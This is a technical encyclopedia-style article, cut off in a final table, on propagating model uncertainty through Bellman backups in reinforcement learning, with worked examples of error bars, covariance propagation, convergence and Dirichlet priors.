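# Uncertainty propagation through Bellman backups in reinforcement learning

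## Why can a policy computed from few observations fail?

Uncertainty propagation through Bellman backups is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that derives rules for controlling a system from recorded experience. A standard reinforcement learning calculation uses a model of the system to estimate the total reward to expect after each decision a controller could make. The technique puts an error bar on each estimate. The error bar covers only the error that comes from building the model from a limited number of observations. Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz introduced the technique in 2008, with industrial control in mind, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*.

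### The task and its values

Researchers usually describe a control task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the expected reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, illustrates this condition with an object moving along a line. Position and velocity together are an adequate state, but position alone is not, because the next position also depends on the velocity.

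A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A good policy earns a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the endless sum finite.

A hypothetical machine has two states, running and tripped. Each hour, while the machine runs, an operator chooses between two settings. The gentle setting gives a reward of 1 and never trips the machine. The hard setting gives a reward of 2 but trips it with probability 0.2. When the machine is tripped, the only action is a restart, which takes an hour and gives a reward of −10. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

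The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. For a policy that picks one definite action in each state, it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\bigr].$$

A Bellman backup uses this equation as an update rule, computing a new value for the left side from the current values on the right. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the backup replaces $Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))$ with the maximum of $Q(s',a')$ over the available actions $a'$. Repeating the backup for all states and actions (value iteration) brings the values closer to those of the best policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state.

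For the machine, all values start at zero. The first round of backups gives 1 for the gentle setting, 2 for the hard one and −10 for the restart. The second round includes the possible trip, so the hard setting gets 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10)) = 1.64, and the gentle one gets 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The values settle at 10 for gentle and 9.02 for hard. The 9.02 assumes one hour at the hard setting and gentle running from then on; an operator who always chose the hard setting would collect only about 1.7.

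### What goes wrong when the model is an estimate

These backups need the true transition probabilities, and on a real plant nobody has them. What engineers do have is a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The simplest estimate of a transition probability is a relative frequency,

$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the log shows action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ how often $s'$ followed. The mean of the recorded rewards serves as $\hat R$. Backups on these estimates, treated as though they were the truth, yield plug-in values.

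Suppose the log holds five hours at the hard setting, and everything else about the machine is known. The chance that none of those hours ended in a trip is $0.8^5$, about one in three. In that case the estimated trip probability is zero, the plug-in value of running hard is 20, and the computed policy is to run hard all the time. That policy's true value is 1.7, while the gentle setting would have earned 10. The backups are correct, and the policy is optimal for the estimated machine. Fifty recorded hours would cut the chance of this wrong choice to about 5 per cent.

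Hans warns that one badly estimated transition probability can dramatically affect the policy even when the estimated MDP is close to the real one overall. This happens because every round of backups reuses the faulty estimate. The problem was known well before the Siemens work. Deisenroth (2009) calls failures of algorithms that rely on over-confident models "model bias" and credits Atkeson and co-workers with reporting them in 1997.

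### Why the maximum comes out too high

One might hope that such errors cancel out, with some policies looking too good and others too bad. They do not cancel, because the calculation keeps only the best-looking action. For any random quantities $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a X_a\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

If each $X_a$ is the true value of an action plus an error, the action with the largest $X_a$ tends to have a positive error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example. From the start state, going right ends the task with reward 0. Going left also earns 0 but leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards come from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so left is the worse choice. But if that state has ten actions and each is tried once, the largest observed reward will on average be about 1.4, and going left will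 look attractive.

The maximum of several estimated action values can be too high even if the individual estimates are not biased upward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves this for a state in which all actions are equally good and the errors sum to zero. With two actions, if one estimate is too low by some amount, the other is too high by the same amount, and the maximum selects the higher one. Backups then carry the excess into the values of every state from which the overrated state can be reached. The effect also occurs outside control. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls it the "optimizer's curse", a name due to Smith and Winkler (2006), and treats it as a general flaw of decisions that optimise an estimated objective.

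For the machine, the predicted value of the computed policy averages 13.3 over all possible five-hour logs. The computed policies actually earn 7.3 on average, and no policy can earn more than 10.

Plug-in values can be biased even when no maximum is taken. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations have the solution $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}R^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ lists the state values and $P^\pi$ and $R^\pi$ hold the transition probabilities and expected rewards under that policy. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, point out that this solution is linear in the rewards but strongly nonlinear in the transition probabilities. Errors in the probabilities therefore bias the estimated values as well as increasing their variance, and small errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in the values, particularly when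 the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to one.

The earlier conference paper *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) nevertheless advises against correcting the bias, because the standard deviation is typically much larger. For the policy that always runs the machine hard, the plug-in value averages 3.5 over five-hour logs instead of 1.7, but its standard deviation is about 13, so subtracting 1.8 from every forecast would help very little. It would be more useful to know how large each forecast's error is likely to be.

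### Two kinds of uncertainty

That width is easy to confuse with a different one. A lottery ticket that pays 100 or nothing on a fair coin toss has an uncertain outcome because of inherent randomness, but there is nothing left to learn about it, since its expected value is exactly 50. With an unlabelled lever that always does the same thing but has never been pulled, all the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the mechanism, which is called model uncertainty. One pull removes it if we already know that the lever is deterministic.

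In the language of MDPs, inherent randomness is the variation between runs of one MDP. Model uncertainty concerns which MDP, out of all those compatible with the data, is the real one. If $G$ is the return of a single run and $M$ the unknown true MDP, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,M)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_M\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,M]\bigr).$$

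The lottery has only the left-hand part of this sum, and the lever has only the right-hand part. The error bars in this line of work, written $\sigma$ or $\sigma Q$, estimate the square root of the right-hand part.

A more random system leaves more model uncertainty after the same number of observations, as Hans and Udluft (2009) explain in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*. With unlimited observations of every transition, model uncertainty vanishes but the randomness remains.

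Mannor and colleagues call the two "internal" and "parametric" variance. Internal variance can be seen by fixing the model and comparing the returns of many runs from the same state under the same policy. Parametric variance can be seen by estimating a model from each of many separate data sets and comparing the values computed from those models. They carried out a version of the second experiment on the records of a mail-order firm that had to decide which of its roughly 1.72 million customers to send a catalogue. The firm could ignore chance variation between individual customers, which averages out over so many, but not errors in the model, which affect the forecast for the whole business. When they divided the records into segments of about 1.5 million transitions, the estimated profit per customer still varied between segments with a standard deviation of about 5 per cent. Even for a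 model with only 64 states, then, 1.5 million transitions can count as few observations.

### Subtracting the error bar

Hans shows how knowing $\sigma$ can change a decision. In his example, two actions in the same state have expected returns of 5 and 4.5, so an ordinary calculation picks the first. But the first estimate is less certain, with a $\sigma$ of 1.7 compared with 0.9 for the second. One standard deviation below their expected returns, the actions are worth 3.3 and 3.6, so the second ranks higher.

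The general rule subtracts a multiple $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) of the standard deviation:

$$Q_u(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \xi\,\sigma Q(s,a).$$

Hans and Udluft call the result a performance limit. The true value should exceed it with a probability that depends on $\xi$ and on the shape of the error distribution. For a normal distribution the picture looks like this:

| | $\xi=-1$ | $\xi=0$ | $\xi=1$ | $\xi=2$ |
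|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action with Q = 5, σ = 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Action with Q = 4.5, σ = 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Probability that the true value is higher than the limit | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.977 |

When $\xi$ rises above 0.625, the preference switches to the action with the safer estimate. A negative $\xi$ favours uncertain actions, which makes sense for someone who wants to explore the system and can tolerate being wrong.

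The 0.84 is the probability that the expected return in the unknown true MDP is above 3.6. It differs from the probability that a single run returns at least 3.6, which also depends on inherent randomness. If the errors in the two action estimates are normal and independent, the riskier action, estimated at 5 against 4.5, has only about a 60 per cent probability of being the better one.

### Why industry asked for it

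Schneegass and Udluft worked in the learning systems department of Siemens, and Martinetz directed an institute at the University of Lübeck. Alexander Hans joined the work as a doctoral student at Siemens. He and Udluft published a much faster approximate version of the approach in 2009. The 2010 book chapter *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, by Schneegass, Hans and Udluft, describes the whole approach.

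Mannor and colleagues had earlier published what they describe as, to their knowledge, the first study of parametric bias and variance in MDPs, computing both for a policy fixed in advance. Schneegass and colleagues ran the error calculation alongside the Bellman backups and used the result to choose the policy. They name independent work by Delage and Mannor (2007) as the closest to theirs. Delage and Mannor pursued a similar goal through convex optimisation and needed special assumptions about the MDP's parameters.

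The easiest way to find out whether a policy is any good is to run it, which takes little effort for a board game or a simulation. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned from several hundred thousand games against itself. An industrial plant such as a gas turbine can't be used this way. Hans notes that observations take time and disturb regular operation, that a poor policy lowers performance or may even damage the equipment during its trial, and that a simulator helps only if one exists and is accurate enough. Plant operators often have records from earlier controllers, so an engineer computes a policy from those records and has to decide whether to install it without having seen it work.

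In this setting, "quality assurance" means avoiding the delivery of an inferior policy, which Hans and Udluft (2010) describe simply as deriving robust policies. The engineer usually gives up some expected performance for greater confidence that the policy will reach a stated minimum. On the invented machine, the engineer would choose the sure 10 from the gentle setting over a forecast of 20 based on five lucky hours.

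## How does a Bellman backup carry model uncertainty into values?

A Bellman backup is a function that computes new values from old values, estimated transition probabilities and estimated rewards. At every backup, Schneegass and colleagues use the standard laboratory calculation for converting error bars on a function's inputs into error bars on its outputs.

### Error propagation in measurement

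Suppose someone measures a room as 10 metres long and 5 metres wide, an area of 50 square metres, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. An error of 0.1 in the length changes the area by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the same error in the width changes it by 10 × 0.1 = 1. The factors 5 and 10 are the partial derivatives of the area with respect to length and width. If the two errors are independent, they partly offset each other on average, and the standard deviation of the area is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. If instead the end of the tape measure has broken off, both sides are wrong by the same unknown amount, and the standard deviation of the area is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

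One formula covers both cases. Let $f$ be a function with several inputs $x$ and several outputs. The Jacobian $D$ is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input, so that $D_{ij} = \partial f_i/\partial x_j$. The covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ has the variances of the inputs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. A positive covariance means that two errors tend to have the same sign. Then

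$$\mathrm{Cov}(f) = D\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,D^T.$$

For the area of the room, $D$ is the single row (5, 10). The formula gives a variance of 1.25 for independent errors, where the off-diagonal entries of $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ are 0, and 2.25 for the broken tape, where they are 0.01. *Extension to several output quantities* writes the formula term by term, with the covariance of two outputs as a sum over all pairs of inputs. Each term is the product of two derivatives and one input covariance.

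Hans describes the formula as a first-order Taylor expansion. It replaces $f$ with a linear approximation around the measured values, so it is exact for linear functions and approximate for all others. The international guide to measurement uncertainty covers functions with a single output. A supplement from the same committee, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), covers functions with any number of outputs. The supplement applies to a Q-function, which has one output for every state and action.

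### The three derivatives of a backup

For a fixed policy $\pi$, which may be random, the backup is

$$Q'(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr], \qquad V(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a')\,Q(s',a').$$

Differentiating it with respect to each kind of input gives three blocks of derivatives:

| Input | Derivative of the new value $Q'(s,a)$ | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Old value $Q(s',a')$ | $\gamma\,\pi(s',a')\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ | $D_{QQ}$ |
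| Transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$ | $D_{QP}$ |
| Reward $R(s,a,s')$ | $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | $D_{QR}$ |

A Bellman backup multiplies an error in a next state's value by the discount factor and the probability of reaching that state. It multiplies an error in a transition's reward by the probability of that transition. The derivative of the backed-up value with respect to a transition probability is the transition's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Derivatives with respect to the probabilities and rewards of other state-action pairs are zero.

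The invented machine from the previous section, always run at the hard setting, has a value of 1.7 when running and −8.5 when tripped. The derivatives of the backup with respect to the two transition probabilities are 2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.5 for running and 2 + 0.9 × (−8.5) = −5.6 for tripping. Since the probabilities must sum to one, an error in one comes with an equal and opposite error in the other, so only the difference between the derivatives, 9.15, matters. If the two states had the same value, an error in the trip probability would not affect the backup. Here, if the true trip probability is one percentage point higher than the estimate, a single backup overstates the value by about 0.09.

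### Why the probabilities stay in the matrix

The errors already in the Q-values and the error added by $P$ and $R$ at each backup come from the same estimates, so they are not independent. Keeping a covariance matrix for the Q-values alone and adding fresh error at each backup would treat them as if they were.

Schneegass and colleagues avoid this by putting $Q$, $P$ and $R$ into one long list of numbers. Their expanded backup computes new Q-values and copies $P$ and $R$ unchanged, so its Jacobian is

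$$D = \begin{pmatrix} D_{QQ} & D_{QP} & D_{QR} \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The starting covariance matrix is

$$C^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathrm{Cov}(P) & \mathrm{Cov}(P,R) \\ 0 & \mathrm{Cov}(P,R)^T & \mathrm{Cov}(R) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row and column contain zeros because the engineer sets the initial Q-values, usually to zero, and so knows them exactly. The other blocks come from the recorded data and a statistical model of how far the estimates may be off.

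For a fixed policy, the calculation then runs as follows:

1. Set all Q-values to zero and fill in $C^0$.
2. Compute $D$ from the current Q-values.
3. Carry out one Bellman backup and replace $C$ with $D\,C\,D^T$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the Q-values and the covariance matrix stop changing.
5. Take the square roots of the diagonal entries that belong to the Q-values. These are the error bars $\sigma Q$.

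The 2008 paper's algorithm computes $D$ from the updated Q-values, whereas its equations use the old ones. This difference slightly changes the intermediate error bars but not the final ones.

If the rewards are known, multiplying out $D\,C\,D^T$ gives four terms for the Q-values:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(Q') = {}& D_{QQ}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q)\,D_{QQ}^T + D_{QP}\,\mathrm{Cov}(P)\,D_{QP}^T \\ &+ D_{QQ}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,P)\,D_{QP}^T + D_{QP}\,\mathrm{Cov}(P,Q)\,D_{QQ}^T.\end{aligned}$$

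The first line contains the discounted old error and the new error. The second line contains the cross terms, which account for the relation between the two. These terms are zero at the first backup, because the initial Q-values have no error, but are generally nonzero from the second backup on. Tracking them requires a very large matrix, with a row and a column for every Q-value, transition probability and reward.

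### A worked example

The smallest example that shows the whole effect has one state and one action. With unknown probability $p$, the state repeats and pays a reward of 1. Otherwise, the process ends and pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. A Beta(8, 2) distribution, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1206, describes the uncertainty about $p$. This is the posterior after starting with a uniform prior and observing seven repeats and one ending.

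The backup is $Q' = p\,(1 + 0.9\,Q)$. At $p = 0.8$, the derivative with respect to the old value $Q$ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the derivative with respect to $p$ is $1 + 0.9\,Q$. The derivative with respect to the probability of ending is zero, so that probability needs no separate treatment.

The first backup gives $Q = 0.8$. The derivative of $Q$ with respect to $p$ is 1, so $Q$ has the same error bar as $p$, 0.12. At this point, any error in $p$ produces an equal error in $Q$. If $p$ is really 0.7, for example, the first backup should have given 0.7.

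In the second backup, $Q$ rises to 1.376. The derivative with respect to $p$ is now 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72, and the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 1.72 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.0145 & 0.0145 \\ 0.0145 & 0.0145 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0 \\ 1.72 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0866 & 0.0355 \\ 0.0355 & 0.0145 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new error bar is the square root of 0.0866, or 0.29. Adding the two errors directly gives the same number without matrices. The old error contributes 0.72 × 0.1206 = 0.087 and the fresh error contributes 1.72 × 0.1206 = 0.207, for a total of 0.294. Independent errors of these sizes would combine to only 0.225.

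The third column of the table shows how much $Q$ changes per unit of error in $p$. Multiplying this by 0.1206 gives $\sigma$.

| Backups | $Q$ | Change in $Q$ per unit change in $p$ | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 2.44 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 6.83 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 10.94 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 12.64 | 1.52 |
| Limit | 2.86 | 12.76 | 1.54 |

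The plug-in value is therefore 2.86 with a standard deviation of 1.54, so a 15 per cent error bar on the probability produces a 54 per cent error bar on the value.

The formula for the value after $m$ backups, $p + \gamma p^2 + \gamma^2 p^3 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1}p^m$, shows why. The third reward arrives only if the state repeats three times, so it depends on $p^3$. If $p$ is lower than the engineer thinks, it is lower at every step, so the errors don't offset each other. In a chain of different states with separately estimated probabilities, an overestimate at one state could offset an underestimate at another.

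The error bar also takes more backups to converge than the value. After ten backups, $Q$ has reached 96 per cent of its limit, but $\sigma$ has reached only 86 per cent. Stopping as soon as the values look stable will therefore give error bars that are too small.

Schneegass and colleagues justify using error propagation by noting that a backup is linear in each input separately. This holds for one backup, but many backups in a row produce a polynomial of high degree in $p$, here $p + \gamma p^2 + \dots$. The 1.54 comes from replacing this curve with its tangent at $p = 0.8$.

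### The closed form

For a fixed policy there is a direct formula for the limit. Let $P^\pi$ now stand for the matrix of transitions between state-action pairs, with entries $P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(s',a')$, so that $D_{QQ} = \gamma P^\pi$. Write $G$ for the blocks $D_{QP}$ and $D_{QR}$ side by side, computed from the final values. In the limit, the derivatives $S$ of the Q-values with respect to all probabilities and rewards satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, $S = G + \gamma P^\pi S$. Solving it for $S$ and applying the propagation formula once gives

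$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q^\pi) = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\, G\, \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Cov}(P) & \mathrm{Cov}(P,R)\\ \mathrm{Cov}(P,R)^T & \mathrm{Cov}(R)\end{pmatrix} G^T\, \bigl((I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\bigr)^T.$$

The part between the two inverses is the local error, which one backup would introduce if the values of all next states were exact. The inverse itself has a simple meaning. Its entry for pairs $x$ and $y$ is $N(x,y)$, the expected discounted number of times the system uses pair $y$ after starting with pair $x$. If the data for different pairs are independent and $\psi(y)$ is the local variance at $y$, the formula reduces to

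$$\sigma^2 Q(x) = \sum_y N(x,y)^2\,\psi(y).$$

For the repeating state, $N$ is 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57 and the local standard deviation is 3.57 × 0.1206 = 0.43. Their product is again 1.54. (That 3.57 appears twice is a coincidence of this example, where $1+\gamma V$ happens to equal $1/(1-\gamma p)$.)

We can check the formula on the machine, using the spread of plug-in values from the previous section. If the machine always runs hard, it spends a discounted total of 8.47 hours at the hard setting. With five recorded hours, the estimated trip probability has a standard deviation of 0.179, so the local error is 9.15 × 0.179 = 1.64. The formula gives a standard deviation of 8.47 × 1.64 = 13.9 for the plug-in value, compared with an actual standard deviation of about 13 over all possible five-hour logs. This check uses the true trip probability, which an engineer would have to replace with an estimate.

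The number of visits can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, so small errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in the values when $\gamma$ is close to one.

Mannor and colleagues published a formula of this kind in 2004, which the 2008 paper does not cite. They derived it by expanding $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ in powers of the error in $P$. Subtracting the product of the means from their second moment, and dropping higher-order terms, leaves four diagonal matrices between the two inverses, whose sum is exactly the local variance from the three derivative blocks. Their expansion also yields an estimate of the bias, which first-order propagation cannot provide. The iterative version has the advantages that it accepts any covariances between the estimates for different state-action pairs and can run while the policy is still changing.

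The off-diagonal entries of $\mathrm{Cov}(Q)$ carry information that the error bars do not. Suppose two actions both lead to the repeating state, one with no reward and the other with a certain reward of 0.5. Each has an error bar of 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.38, so the intervals overlap almost completely. Yet the second action is better by exactly 0.5 whatever $p$ may be. The variance of the difference is

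$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)\bigr) = \sigma^2Q(s,a_1) + \sigma^2Q(s,a_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Q(s,a_1),Q(s,a_2)\bigr),$$

which is zero here. Schneegass and colleagues compute these covariances but use only the diagonal to select actions, and they name the rest as future work.

### Does the calculation always converge?

According to a convergence theorem in the 2008 paper, the iteration for a finite MDP with a discount factor between 0 and 1 has a unique fixed point $(Q^*, C^*)$ "almost surely", whatever the initial Q-values. The theorem covers both evaluating a policy and finding the best one.

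The proof relies on the established convergence of the Q-values, which do not depend on the covariance matrix. $D$ therefore converges as well, to some $D^*$, and the remaining updates can be studied through the powers $(D^*)^n$. The first block in the top row of $(D^*)^n$ is $(D^*_{QQ})^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so any error assigned to the initial Q-values fades out. The other two blocks are the sums of $(D^*_{QQ})^i D^*_{QP}$ and $(D^*_{QQ})^i D^*_{QR}$ for $i$ from 0 to $n-1$, which tend to the expressions with the inverse. Schneegass and colleagues add in the 2010 chapter that the fixed point depends only on $\mathrm{Cov}(P)$, $\mathrm{Cov}(R)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)$. The identity blocks of $D$ leave these three unchanged.

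The words "almost surely" appear because, according to the proof, $I - D^*_{QQ}$ is invertible "for all but finitely many" matrices $D^*_{QQ}$. For a fixed policy, this caution is unnecessary because $I-\gamma P^\pi$ is always invertible. To see this, suppose $(I-\gamma P^\pi)x = 0$ for some vector $x$, so that $x = \gamma P^\pi x$. Each row of $P^\pi$ consists of probabilities that sum to one, so each entry of $P^\pi x$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$ and cannot exceed the largest of them in absolute value. The largest absolute value in $x$ is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, that value must be zero, so $x = 0$ is the only solution.

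The theorem also requires a positive definite starting matrix, but the paper's own $C^0$ has rows of zeros, so it is not positive definite. The proof does not use this condition, so for a fixed policy the result still holds and is stronger than stated in the paper.

### When two actions tie

When the goal is to find the best policy, the backup takes the maximum over actions, and $D_{QQ}$ contains the policy that picks the currently highest-valued action. If each state has a single best action under the estimated model, the policy stops changing after a finite number of backups, and the results for fixed policies then apply. If two actions tie for best, the values still converge but $D$ may not.

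In a small example with $\gamma = 0.9$, state X gives a reward of 1.9 and leads to Y, and Y gives no reward and leads to X. Their values are 10 and 9. In a third state, one action gives no reward and leads to X, and the other gives 0.9 and leads to Y, so both are worth exactly 9. Starting from zero, the backups put the second action ahead by 0.9, then the first by 0.81, then the second by 0.729. The lead keeps shrinking by a tenth, but the leading action changes with every backup. If the reward of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and everything else is certain, the error bar for the third state's value alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever. Convergence of $Q$ therefore does not guarantee convergence of $D$, and the theorem fails.

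"Almost surely" is defensible as a statement about ties, because an exact tie between two estimates has probability zero when noisy rewards vary on a continuous scale. Ties are less rare with counted transitions and whole-number rewards. A fixed tie-breaking rule often stops the alternation (though not in this example, where no two backups before the limit produce an exact tie), but the result then depends on the rule. Suppose the repeating state offers a second action, leaving, with a known reward of 2.86, exactly the plug-in value of staying. If the rule selects staying, the error bar for staying is 1.54. If it selects leaving, the error bar for staying is 0.43, because staying then means one more attempt followed by a known reward.

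*Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) treats the optimal Q-values as a function that the Bellman equation defines implicitly, and differentiates that equation to find how estimation errors behave as the amount of data grows. If every state of the true MDP has a unique best action, the errors of the estimated optimal values approach a normal distribution, whose covariance matrix has the same inverse on both sides of a middle term. (The paper's printed middle term lacks a factor $\gamma^2$ that the differentiation produces.) If the best policy is not unique, the estimated best action can switch between equally good ones. The effect of an error then depends on its direction, and the limiting distribution need not be normal.

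The choice between staying and leaving is an example. The best attainable value rises with $p$ when $p$ is above 0.8, but when $p$ is lower the operator can still get 2.86 by leaving. Under the straight-line approximation with normal errors, the best attainable value has a standard deviation of 0.90 and averages 0.61 above the plug-in value, and neither tie-breaking rule produces these numbers.

Near ties cause the same problem. If leaving yields 2.70, staying is the unique best choice under the estimated model, and the iteration converges to an error bar of 1.54. But the best attainable value, by the same approximation, has a standard deviation of only 0.95, because the option to leave limits the loss. The problem arises when the gap between the two actions is small relative to the uncertainty, which is common with few observations. Some tasks also have exact ties by design. One benchmark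 in the 2008 paper is a symmetric archery target, where an archer in a corner field can move towards the centre by two equally good routes.

Later theory has mostly excluded ties or smoothed them away. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) gives a limit theorem for the plug-in value of the estimated optimal policy, assuming that policies noticeably different from the true optimum have strictly lower values. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the recursion makes the problem worse because the maximum also enters the values of all later decisions. For long-run average rewards, they replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth substitute, the softmax, and obtain valid confidence intervals without needing a consistent estimate of the optimal policy. They must then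 control the difference between the smoothed value and the true optimum.

An engineer who wants to install a particular policy can avoid most of this, because they need to know how well that policy will do rather than the best attainable value. The computed policy will not switch to leaving if $p$ turns out to be low. The engineer can let the backups find a policy, break any ties, then hold the policy fixed and apply the closed form to it. For the policy that stays, 1.54 is then the right first-order error bar, even if there was a tie. The performance limit of Schneegass and colleagues also refers to the computed policy. The error bar does not remove the upward bias from maximising.

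## What has to be assumed about the model's uncertainty?

The engineer has to build the starting covariance matrix from the log and from assumptions about the plant. If the matrix understates the error in one transition probability, the backups never correct the mistake, and every error bar that depends on that probability is too small.

### Error bars from counts

The frequentist approach uses the log alone. It estimates a transition probability by its relative frequency and treats the recorded successors of a state-action pair like repeated throws of a loaded die, so that their counts follow a multinomial distribution. For two successors $s'$ and $s''$ of the same pair, Schneegass and colleagues use the covariance

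$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\hat P(s'|s,a),\hat P(s''|s,a)\bigr) = \frac{\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(\delta - \hat P(s''|s,a)\bigr)}{n(s,a)-1},$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if $s'$ and $s''$ are the same state and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single probability is therefore $\hat P(1-\hat P)/(n-1)$. Covariances between different successors are negative or zero, because an overestimate for one successor has to come out of the others. For the reward of a transition, they take the mean of the recorded rewards and divide their variance by $n(s,a,s')-1$.

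Dividing by $n-1$ makes the estimated variance of a transition probability correct on average over many logs, but the estimate from a single short log can be far off. If the machine's five recorded hours at the hard setting contain no trip, the formula gives the trip probability a standard deviation of zero instead of the actual 0.179. Since the engineer knows the rewards, the false forecast of 20 for always running hard then also has an error bar of zero, and subtracting any multiple of that error bar leaves the forecast unchanged. Logs without a trip are also the only five-hour logs that lead to the wrong policy, so the error bar is zero in every case where the engineer needs it to correct the policy.

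With a single observation the formula gives 0/0, and an untried action has no estimate. Hans and Udluft write that relative frequencies usually give good results in practice, but that the error bars are often too small when there are few observations.

### Error bars from a prior

The Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, the prior, and updates it with the log to obtain the posterior. The usual prior for a list of probabilities that must sum to one is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter $\alpha(s')$ for each possible successor, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms $P(s'|s,a)^{\alpha(s')-1}$. The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, and its parameters are the old ones plus the counts:

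$$\alpha^d(s') = \alpha(s') + n(s,a,s').$$

So $\alpha(s')$ acts like a number of imaginary observations made before the log began. If $\alpha^d_0$ is the sum of the posterior parameters over all successors, the estimate and its covariance are

$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{\alpha^d(s')}{\alpha^d_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\hat P(s'|s,a),\hat P(s''|s,a)\bigr) = \frac{\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(\delta-\hat P(s''|s,a)\bigr)}{\alpha^d_0+1}.$$

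The covariance has the same form as before but a different divisor. The Beta(8, 2) distribution in the previous section was the two-outcome case, with $\alpha=1$ for each outcome and counts of seven repeats and one ending.

For the machine's five hours without a trip, setting $\alpha=1$ for both outcomes gives a trip probability of 1/7 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The forecast for always running hard drops from 20 to 6.3, with an error bar of 10.5, so the engineer chooses the gentle setting, which is certain to return 10.

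For rewards, Schneegass and colleagues suggest a normal distribution with a normal-gamma prior over its unknown mean and variance. If the variance is known, a normal prior for the mean is enough. In their smallest test problems the rewards have variance 1, and the prior for the mean is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. After one observed reward of 1, the estimate of the mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The frequentist formula is undefined after a single observation because it would divide by zero.

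### Choosing the prior

Setting $\alpha=1$ is a mild assumption when there are two possible outcomes, but a strong one when there are many states. Suppose a plant has 100 states, and an operator has tried an action twice in one state, reaching the same successor both times. The table gives the estimated probability of this successor after two such observations and after twenty.

| Estimator | After 2 of 2 | σ | After 20 of 20 | σ |
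|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| Dirichlet, α = 2/100 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.060 |

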